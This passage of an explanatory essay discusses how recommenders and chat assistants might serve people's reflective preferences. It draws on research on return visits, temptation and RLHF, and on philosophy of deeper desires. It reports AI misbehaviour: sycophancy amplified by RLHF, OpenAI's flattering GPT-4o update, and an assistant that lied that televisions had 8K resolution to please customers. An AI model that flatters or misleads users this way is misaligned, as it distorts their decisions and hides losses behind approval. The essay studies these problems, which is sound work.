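The base rate μ covers visits unrelated to earlier ones. A session causes an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through its value. Both depend on what the person saw in that session. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

The table compares two sessions. It uses the fading speeds from the paper's simulations (β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1) and made-up values for α₁ and α₂, and measures time in days.

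| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Extra visits per day after a valuable session (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each session causes 0.5 extra visits in total, so a system can distinguish them by the timing of those visits but not by the number. The moreish session causes extra visits at about twice the rate at first, but two days later the valuable one causes them at about four times the rate.

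Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data would separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds and the person has seen varied enough content. The proof also assumes that what the platform shows does not depend on when the person visited before, which would not hold for a feed that adapts after every visit. In simulations, the method recovered what users valued. Ranking by engagement delivered only about half as much value when users' impulsive tastes conflicted even slightly with what they valued. The method could not separate the two effects when they faded at the same speed.

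The simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, and the method had a lot of data. One test used about a million sessions from a single user, which someone visiting ten times a day would take roughly 280 years to generate, so a real platform would have to pool data from many similar people.

A bigger problem is the assumption that impulses have no lasting effect. An addicted smoker, for example, may return to the tobacconist for decades. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction, but in the experiment with paid reductions, three weeks of lower use still had an effect six weeks later. If habits last that long, the method will count some of them as value. It can also miss value, because the woman looking for a flat will stop visiting the listings site once she has found a good one there.

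Even so, return visits are probably a better sign of how much people value a platform than minutes watched. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that people who get more value from a platform tend to keep using it for longer. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that using surveys about individual posts in ranking can improve retention. So what people say they want seems to overlap with what brings them back.

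### When people describe a better version of themselves

All these alternatives assume that people's considered answers or long-run behaviour reflect what they want better than engagement does. Many economists would object to relying on the answers. Milli and colleagues note that stated preferences may not predict what people do, and that people may say what they think a researcher hopes to hear. A request for more documentaries, like the DVD renters' lists, may show only what someone thinks they ought to watch.

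Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give an example from their own experience in *Recommendation and Temptation*. When Netflix still mailed DVDs, one of them signed up, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

They conclude that a platform should consider what people will choose as well as what would be good for them. In their model, each option has an enrichment value, which is what the person gets out of it, and a temptation value, which affects only whether she picks it. She chooses the option with the highest weighted average of the two. The numbers below are made up, including the weight on enrichment, which is 0.4 when she chooses and 0.8 when she gives a rating.

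| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious film | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| Good drama | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reality show | 3 | 10 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Scrolling on her phone | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

If the service offers only the serious film, she scrolls on her phone instead and gets 2. If it offers only the drama, she watches it and gets 7. If it adds the reality show, she watches that and gets 3. The best recommendation is therefore the drama alone, although the film has the highest rating and the reality show would get the most clicks. Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with access to all these values should recommend whatever leads to the most enrichment, given what the person will choose. In simulations and on a dataset of film ratings, their method did better than relying on choices alone or recommending the most enriching items.

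A real platform has to estimate the film's enrichment (u) and temptation (v). If it knew the two weights, it could calculate both values from the film's scores, because 0.4u + 0.6v = 5.2 and 0.8u + 0.2v = 8.4 only when u = 10 and v = 2. Anwar and colleagues let temptation affect ratings too, and assume only that it affects them less than it affects choices. But they don't account for people who inflate their ratings to flatter themselves. If a user adds two points to every film she thinks she ought to admire, the method will overestimate how enriching those films are.

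The objection is strongest against the comparison of feeds with general values, because someone can sincerely care about protecting nature and still want a feed full of football. It is weaker against the answers about particular tweets, because people were asked what they wanted to see rather than what they believed in. It is weakest against the time limits, because those participants did more than describe themselves. They let an app lock them out and would have paid to keep it. The effect was also as strong after 12 weeks as at the start, and many idealised resolutions don't last that long.

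## Chat assistants trained on momentary approval

Participants in the time-limit experiment set their limits a day before the temptation arrived, whereas chat assistants learn largely from judgements that people make on the spot, such as the comparisons used in RLHF. OpenAI has also trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during conversations. These judgements seem to be better evidence than clicks because people are evaluating the answer, but they usually do so before anyone has acted on it, when praise already feels good and bad advice has not yet done any harm. An assistant trained this way can become sycophantic, meaning it affirms what users think or do even when they are wrong.

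### From a quick verdict to a habit of flattery

Suppose a man asks an assistant about his plan to leave his job and open a bakery. One answer praises the plan, and the other points out that he has forgotten to budget for rent. Using made-up numbers, the praise is worth 3 to him now and nothing later, while the frank answer is worth −1 now and 5 later. Choosing a day in advance, he would pick the frank answer, which is worth 4 in total compared with 3 for the praise. But with a present bias of β = 0.75, the frank answer is worth only −1 + 0.75 × 5 = 2.75 when he reads it, so he prefers the praise. His preference reverses just as the gym member's did. A hired rater has even less reason to think about the rent, because the rater won't have to pay it.

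Now suppose that raters prefer the praise 60% of the time. A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula will give the praise ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more reward than the frank answer. Developers then train the assistant to earn more reward, with a penalty for straying too far from how it answered before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of this training:

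new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(w × reward)

Here w is the strength of the optimisation, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. In the bakery example, each unit of w multiplies the odds of praise by 1.5. The table assumes the assistant praised the plan 20% of the time before training.

| Strength of optimisation (w) | Chance that the assistant praises the plan |
|---|---|
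| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed habit in the assistant. Unlimited data would not prevent this, because the reward model would only reproduce the raters' preference more exactly.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, under weak optimisation, flattery grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Training can therefore reduce flattery even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to each of nine frank answers 60% of the time, but a tenth frank answer is so helpful that they choose it over the flattering one 99% of the time. The flattering answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its reward is about 0.09 below the average for the frank answers, so training makes it slightly less common. Writing better criticism is therefore one way to reduce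 flattery.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers to pick from. On most questions, however, the corrections scored higher, and the same procedure strengthened honesty by making agreement less common.

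A short-term desire for approval is only one possible cause of the bias. Raters may find agreement kinder, but they may also share the user's mistake, and then they need better information. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as happens with thumbs-up ratings. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from growing. In the bakery example, the penalty would be 0.41, the amount the praise gained from the raters. Unwarranted agreement is hard to detect reliably, since an assistant could learn to flatter in ways that the detector misses.

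### Why more raters do not help

Companies can collect more comparisons, which works well against random mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use simple algebra to explain why it fails against a shared bias. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would prefer an answer under good conditions. If a fraction f of the judgements come from people in a state that raises this probability by δ, the observed share is

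p = p₀ + fδ

The number of raters does not appear in the formula, so adding raters does not reduce the bias. Suppose p₀ is 50%, a fifth of the judgements come from people in such a state, and the state raises their preference for the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. The observed share is then 53%. With 100 independent judgements, the margin of error is about 10 points, which is too wide to detect the 3-point bias. With 10,000 it is about 1 point, and the developer can be confident that raters prefer the comforting answer. A larger sample would help if the state pushed some people towards that answer and others equally far away from it, because δ would then average zero.

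This can happen even if raters do not influence one another, as long as their errors lean the same way. Agreement among raters does not rule it out, because people with the same bias tend to agree. If the raters also work for the same contractor under the same conditions, the developer has less independent evidence than it seems. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but does not change the average bias.

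They are particularly concerned that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading disturbing material, may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. This idea resembles Loewenstein's account of craving, but it is still a hypothesis, and the numbers are illustrative. However, the algebra holds for any shared bias, including a taste for praise.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

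In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

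Automated evaluations of the update before release looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The trial was a poor check on the thumbs-up reward because both relied on what users liked at the time. A product that exploits a short-term desire is likely to do well in such a trial.

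This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, not an experimental result. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and did not separate their effects in its account. Still, the explanation is credible because OpenAI had access to the training records and had little to gain from blaming its own reward signal. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to allow testers' doubts to block a release even when the metrics look good.

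### What flattery does to people

Controlled experiments can show whether people are worse off for getting the answers they prefer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models flattered users, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the writer did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Reddit voters are not always right, and the rates may be quite different for the latest assistants because these models are now several generations old.

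Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the flattering chatbot changed their answers compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

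| What participants rated after the live chat | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | −0.49 |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | +0.46 |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read critical replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

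These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may be due to criticism making people contrite rather than flattery making them stubborn. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The results for the imagined conflicts, where a crowd had already judged the behaviour, are better evidence that flattery distorts judgement.

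In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They assigned each person to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions. The topics involved questionable choices, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so flattery had a good chance of doing harm.

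The effects were small. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The gap between their willingness to seek advice from friends and family and from the chatbot was 0.37 points narrower than in the neutral group. This is evidence of a mild shift towards relying on the chatbot, but they did not spend less time with other people, and they were no less humble about their own opinions.

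In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the flattering version. They were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. Nearly half chose another version, so a developer who trained a single assistant on these votes would impose the majority's taste on many people who didn't share it.

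The three-week study also raises a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. People with the flattering chatbot continued to find it more helpful than the neutral group found theirs, and felt increasingly understood by it. The harm was in how they felt about other people, which a survey about the chatbot would not detect. Return visits, which Agarwal and colleagues proposed as a sign of value, could also be misleading, because flattery makes people more willing to come back. Asking people for their judgment later helps only if they have found out by then what the advice led to.

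### Judging advice after seeing the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters the consequences before asking for their verdict. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In ordinary RLHF, a rater has to predict how the advice will turn out, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn more reward by making people too optimistic. The new method removes this incentive in four steps:

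1. The user, or a language model playing the user, talks to the assistant and makes a decision.
2. Another language model simulates what happens next, without relying on what the assistant claimed.
3. A rater sees the conversation and the outcome, and compares them with another conversation and its outcome.
4. Training proceeds as usual, using these comparisons.

The main test was a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or none. The assistant can see the features, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product was $1,000 scores 0.67.

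Liang and colleagues used a large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, in place of human raters and trained small assistants on 10,000 comparisons for each task. The table shows the results for one of them, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Actual benefit to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
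| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The assistant trained with immediate feedback learned to please customers by misleading them. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution, but it claimed that two did. The assistant trained with hindsight told the customer that none was suitable.

The researchers then tested a newer assistant, Llama-3-8B, with 200 people, half of whom used the version trained on immediate feedback. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

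| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first ratings would see almost no difference between the two assistants. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can hide a large loss. But the experimenters gave participants their requirements, so the study tested whether people got what they had been told to look for, not what they would want on reflection.

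The method had less effect on flattery than on lying about televisions. On a test of how much an assistant changes its answers to suit the user's stated preferences, Llama-3-8B scored 68.5% before training, 70.0% after training on immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with hindsight.

The simulated consequences may be wrong. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the assistant tells the user, so distorting its answers would not earn the assistant better ratings. That protects users from manipulation but not from ordinary error. If the simulator was trained on too many success stories about bakeries, it will show most of them thriving, and raters will reward the assistant for encouraging people to open one. Running more simulations won't remove this error, because it biases every rater in the same way.

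In the shop, the less accurate simulator lowered the customer's benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12, but it mainly had to work out whether a product had a certain feature. Predicting how a new business or a quarrel will end is far harder. The simulation also misses consequences that occur after it stops. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, stopping after 10 steps can distort the comparison of two answers by up to 3.1 units, out of a possible 10. Stopping after 50 steps reduces this to about 0.05. The developer also has to choose when the rater looks back, because no simulation can determine which of the rater's judgments should count. For example, a smoker might be pleased with a cigarette a minute after lighting it and regret it an hour later.

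### When people change their answers

Hindsight feedback assumes that a later verdict is better than an earlier one, but people also change their answers for other reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often this happens. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including the patients' dependent children, years on the waiting list and past drinking. The main analysis used 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six appeared twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them.

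On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their usual answer, depending on the comparison. For example, someone who chose the first patient eight times out of ten departed from their usual answer 20% of the time. People changed their answers more often when the choice was difficult. Those who took longer to decide were also less consistent, so carelessness cannot explain all of the changes.

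Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split the participants at the median on two measures, consistency of answers and consistency of the fitted models. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less consistent half on both measures than for the 147 in the more consistent half on both.

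For the less consistent group, predictions also got worse with time. The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. The error rate rose as more questions passed when they trained on the first, third or fourth session, and the rise narrowly missed statistical significance when they trained on the second. Purely random answers would make predictions equally inaccurate the next day and a week later, so the rising error suggests that the way some people chose changed over time.

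The choices do not show whether the drift was an improvement. Many of the more consistent participants relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or become tired and stopped reading the other features. Temptation is an unlikely explanation, because giving a kidney to an imaginary patient brings no immediate reward. People can therefore be inconsistent without being torn between a short-term desire and a reflective preference, so a developer who treats every changed answer as a lapse will often be wrong.

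| Why the answer changed | Typical pattern | How to treat the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Varies in both directions, with no trend | Average several answers to the same question |
| Temptation | Moves towards the immediate reward when it is near, and back again afterwards | Keep answers given in advance, at the time and afterwards separate |
| Considered change of mind | Moves and stays there, for reasons the person can give | Give recent answers more weight |

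The wrong treatment can make things worse. If a developer gives more weight to recent answers from someone who has just been tempted, the AI will learn the temptation as her preference. If the developer averages the answers of someone who has changed her mind, the AI will serve a mix of her old and new preferences that she has never held.

The patterns can also be hard to tell apart. Fatigue can produce a steady drift that looks like a considered change. The assistant can produce one too. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of flattery left people more inclined to ask a chatbot for advice. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Suppose a writer asks an assistant for blunt criticism in January but by March rates its praise higher than its criticism. He has probably reconsidered if he explains that blunt comments made him stop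 writing, but probably not if he still asks for them on next month's draft.

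## Which preferences count as the deeper ones

The writer who turned against blunt criticism could explain why he had changed his mind, but many people want incompatible things without changing their minds. Suppose a doctor warns Nora that her blood sugar is rising, and she resolves to give up desserts but lapses a few times. On the morning of her best friend's wedding, she plans to eat no cake and asks the assistant on her phone to hold her to it. That evening the bride hands her a slice, and Nora eats it because it looks delicious and she wants to join in the celebration. The next day she is sorry that she broke her resolution but glad that she shared the cake.

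If the assistant is meant to serve Nora's reflective preferences, its developers have to decide what those are. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several standards, which lead to different answers about the slice.

### The self that makes the plans

Kleinberg and colleagues treated the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Economists who study present bias often do much the same when they judge a person's welfare by δ alone. One argument for this standard is that people usually consider more consequences when they plan ahead than when the food is in front of them. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, also mention the argument that a person holds the long-run preference at more points in time. Nora would choose to refuse the cake on every day before the wedding, and would choose to eat it only once she was at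 the table.

Bernheim and Rangel doubt this count. They also describe the opposite view, that people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. At breakfast, Nora may not have pictured the bride holding out the plate. Plans can also be rigid or self-denying. A man who puts off every holiday until he retires may never reverse a preference, and may still wish he had lived differently.

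Sometimes an impulse reflects a person's values better than their plan does. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn resolves to turn in Jim, a runaway slave who has become his friend. When the moment comes, he can't do it, and he blames his own weakness. Most readers think his affection for Jim is more truly his own than the rule he was brought up with.

A defender of the long-run self can reply that a better planner would have left room for holidays and friends. That is probably true, but the reply corrects the plan by some other standard instead of accepting it. Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't help much either. Nora would have to answer before the cake arrived, so her answer would be, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, another choice, this one made in advance.

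### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked for the deeper preference in people's attitudes to their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he called a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. One important kind of second-order desire, which he called a second-order volition, is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

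Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants to act on the desire to abstain. The willing addict is happy to be moved by his craving. The "wanton" also has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. All three may take the drug equally often, but only the unwilling addict takes it against his own will. Frankfurt's account explains this difference without appealing to anyone else's opinion of drugs, which makes it attractive to a developer who doesn't want to impose a view of the good life.

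But second-order desires can also conflict or come from outside influences. Suppose Nora wishes she didn't want desserts, but only because she has absorbed years of advertising about thin women, and she wishes she could stop caring about being thin. Her third-order desire opposes her second-order one, and a fourth-order desire could oppose the third. If a higher-order desire always outranks a lower one, there is no obvious level at which to stop.

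Frankfurt replied that a person can stop the regress by identifying decisively with one of her desires, which makes questions about further levels irrelevant. He later required this identification to be wholehearted, meaning free of conflict at the higher level. The philosopher Greenspan explains that Frankfurt first introduced this condition to block the regress. But a person may stop asking questions because she is tired or stubborn. Some people with anorexia wholeheartedly endorse their refusal to eat, but few doctors would take that as proof that they most deeply want to starve.

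Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) starts from the similar observation that what people most want may not be what finally moves them. Watson looked instead to what a person judges worth wanting, whatever the level of the desire. This better explains why the unwilling addict's resolve has authority, since he thinks life without the drug is better. It doesn't help with Huck, whose considered judgement is the part of him that is wrong.

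### What a better-informed person would want

Theorists in another tradition correct a person's desires with facts. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1977 that people's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing. When adding up preferences across a society, he also left out antisocial ones such as sadism and envy.

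In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly calls the relevant information to mind. He considered the desires that remain afterward to be the rational ones. Critics point out that a person can lose a desire this way even if it wasn't a mistake to have it. For example, picturing digestion in enough detail might put anyone off wedding cake.

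Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids part of this problem by turning the informed person into an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would not be ill or thirsty, so his desires for himself are no guide. Railton therefore asks what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is clear liquids.

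This works well for Lonnie, who lacks one fact and would be grateful for it, but less well for choices between ways of life. David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could hold all the information at once, because knowing what a life is like requires experiencing it firsthand, and some experiences depend on not having had others. A jaded restaurant critic can't also know what it is like to find every meal a treat. Sobel considered letting someone live each life in turn, forget it, and get all the memories back at the end, but he doubted that she could then compare the lives fairly from a single point of view.

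Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person who had absorbed all this would be very different from the one who needs advice. It is unclear why Nora should accept the verdict of someone so unlike her. Railton would answer that the adviser is concerned for Nora as she is. Even so, an adviser who has outgrown most of Nora's interests might advise her well about her health but poorly about her friendships.

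One can require only the facts relevant to the choice instead of full information. Nora would probably accept correction from a version of herself who knew how much sugar was in the slice and how she would feel on Monday. But someone has to decide which facts are relevant, and when the choice is of a career or faith, much of the disagreement is about which facts those are.

### Counting only the choices that agree

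Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid speculating about ideal selves by relying on choices people actually make. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that can affect the choice but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to which option is better. These include when the choice is made, the order of a list and the default. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the person's choices between the two conflict, the options stay unranked.

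Suppose Nora can have fruit, one slice of cake or three slices, and her choices depend on when she makes them.

| Available options | Her choice in the morning | Her choice at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit or one slice | Fruit | One slice |
| One slice or three slices | One slice | One slice |
| Fruit or three slices | Fruit | Three slices |
| All three | Fruit | One slice |

She never takes three slices when she could have one, so one slice is unambiguously better than three. The rule does not rank fruit against either one slice or three. An assistant following it could steer her away from the third slice but would have no basis for choosing between fruit and the first slice.

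The ranking can have gaps even when the conditions stay the same. In an example from the paper, someone chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, but picks *a* when all three are available. This makes *a* better than *b* and *b* better than *c*, but leaves *a* and *c* unranked, because the person has chosen each of them when the other was available. The ranking can never go round in a circle, though. If it did, someone offered only the options in the circle couldn't choose any of them, because a better one would always be available, and people always choose something.

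Because the rule is so cautious, it often gives little guidance. For β-δ discounters, Bernheim and Rangel prove that one plan is unambiguously better than another only if it wins even when its rewards are discounted by βδ at every step, while the other plan's rewards are discounted by β only once. This is because people can reach a decision through a long series of smaller ones, and present bias can influence each of them. Suppose Nora has a β of 0.95 from one day to the next and no other discounting. She would give up a pleasure worth 1 today for any health benefit worth more than about 1.05 in a month. But the benefit would be unambiguously better than the pleasure only if it were worth more than 1/0.95³⁰, or about 4.7. If the benefit were a year away, it would have to be worth about 135 million. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may be useful for short-term procrastination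 but not for retirement.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, some American visitors to Britain step in front of cars because they look only to the left, which isn't evidence that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel also argue that repeated drug use distorts the brain's forecasts of reward whenever the person sees something associated with the drug. If so, commitments that addicts make in advance are better evidence of what they want. It is unclear whether a slice of cake affects Nora's forecasts in a similar way or whether she simply likes cake.

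Another restriction counts only the choices that people make all at once and fully commit to. For ordinary decisions about saving and spending, the best plan is then the one the person prefers at the first moment. This comes close to the long-run standard, but it favors the first moment partly because nobody can choose what to consume in the past, so later choices never show how a person would weigh past pleasures against future ones.

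### Subtracting the mistakes

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. When someone's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some of them as mistakes, caused by limited attention, information, reasoning or self-control. The economist then reconstructs the preferences the person would have without these limits, and uses them to judge what is good for that person.

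This is sensible when there is an objective measure of the mistake. If two energy companies sell the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, it has almost certainly made a mistake. But often we can't tell which choice was the error. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given the mug and could sell it wanted $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we still don't know whether the choosers' price was too low or the owners' price was too high.

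Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If his reasons don't settle how to weigh health against pleasure, he makes no error by following his inclination, which changes with the display just as Joe's does. Removing Joe's limitations therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a stable preference.

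Economists who purify preferences in effect picture a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Infante and colleagues see no evidence that such an agent exists. The long-run self, or system 2, may not be that agent, because there is no particular reason why it should have a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own. System 2 evolved later than system 1 and mainly helps when system 1 gets into difficulty.

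Reflection can make preferences consistent, but often in more than one way. The statistician Leonard Savage initially preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together these choices broke his own rules for rational decisions. After redescribing the gambles, he reversed the second choice. Infante and colleagues do not object to this, but they see no reason to think that his reasoning led to the uniquely correct answer.

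*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing rationality as a way of reasoning from rationality as a structure of a person's attitudes. On the second view, purified preferences are coherent ones, and no inner agent has to produce them. This answers the complaint about psychology but not the one about Joe, whose attitudes would be coherent whether he always preferred the fruit or always preferred the cake.

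Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version, which they call regularisation. Economists who map unemployment assign each worker one home, although some people have two and some have none. The map is useful even though some of these assignments are arbitrary. Similarly, an AI could use a tidy model of Nora's preferences without treating it as a discovery about what she wanted all along. Developers who took this view would have less reason to be confident in the model when Nora disagreed with it.

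### Extrapolating a whole species

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a machine powerful enough to shape everyone's future should be guided by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would give him box B.

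Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) combines ideal preferences with a second-order wish to be a different sort of person, and applies both to everyone. It appeals to people who worry about making today's moral mistakes permanent. If a slave-owning society had built a powerful AI that served its members' existing preferences, the AI might have preserved slavery indefinitely. An AI that served what they would have wanted if they had learned and debated more might have helped end it.

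But extrapolation may lead different people to different wishes. It may even lead the same person to different wishes, because the order in which people hear arguments can affect which ones convince them. Yudkowsky's answer was that the machine should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This makes the proposal safer, but nobody knows how much agreement there would be. Rosati's objection also applies more strongly here, since people who had grown wiser together for centuries might seem very strange to those alive today. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice.

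### Letting people define their own biases

Stuart Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that an AI separate a person's behaviour into a reward function and a bias, counting something as a bias only if the person would endorse calling it one. The evidence for this comes from meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences and decisions. These include wanting not to be swayed by factors such as prejudice or worry, and wanting one's decisions to have qualities such as consistency over time.

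When preferences at different levels conflict, Armstrong lets the higher level win, and he uses two examples to show why two levels are not enough. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser supposedly ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry, then switched to blueberry when told there was also cherry. Most people would rather not decide like that, so they have a meta-preference that an option they don't choose should make no difference to their decision. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake goes against this meta-preference, because she switches to a smaller slice if someone removes the largest. She would defend this choice on reflection, so she has a third-level preference that makes an exception for manners.

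Armstrong uses Frankfurt's hierarchy for a different purpose, but faces the same regress. He stops after three levels of preferences about preferences because further levels might never settle. That is a reasonable practical choice, but it doesn't explain why the top level should override the others. The AI also has to find out what people endorse, and its choice of questions can influence their answers. Armstrong suggests relying on behaviour from before the AI could affect it, such as the past year's, and staying close to the meta-preferences that people hold most strongly.

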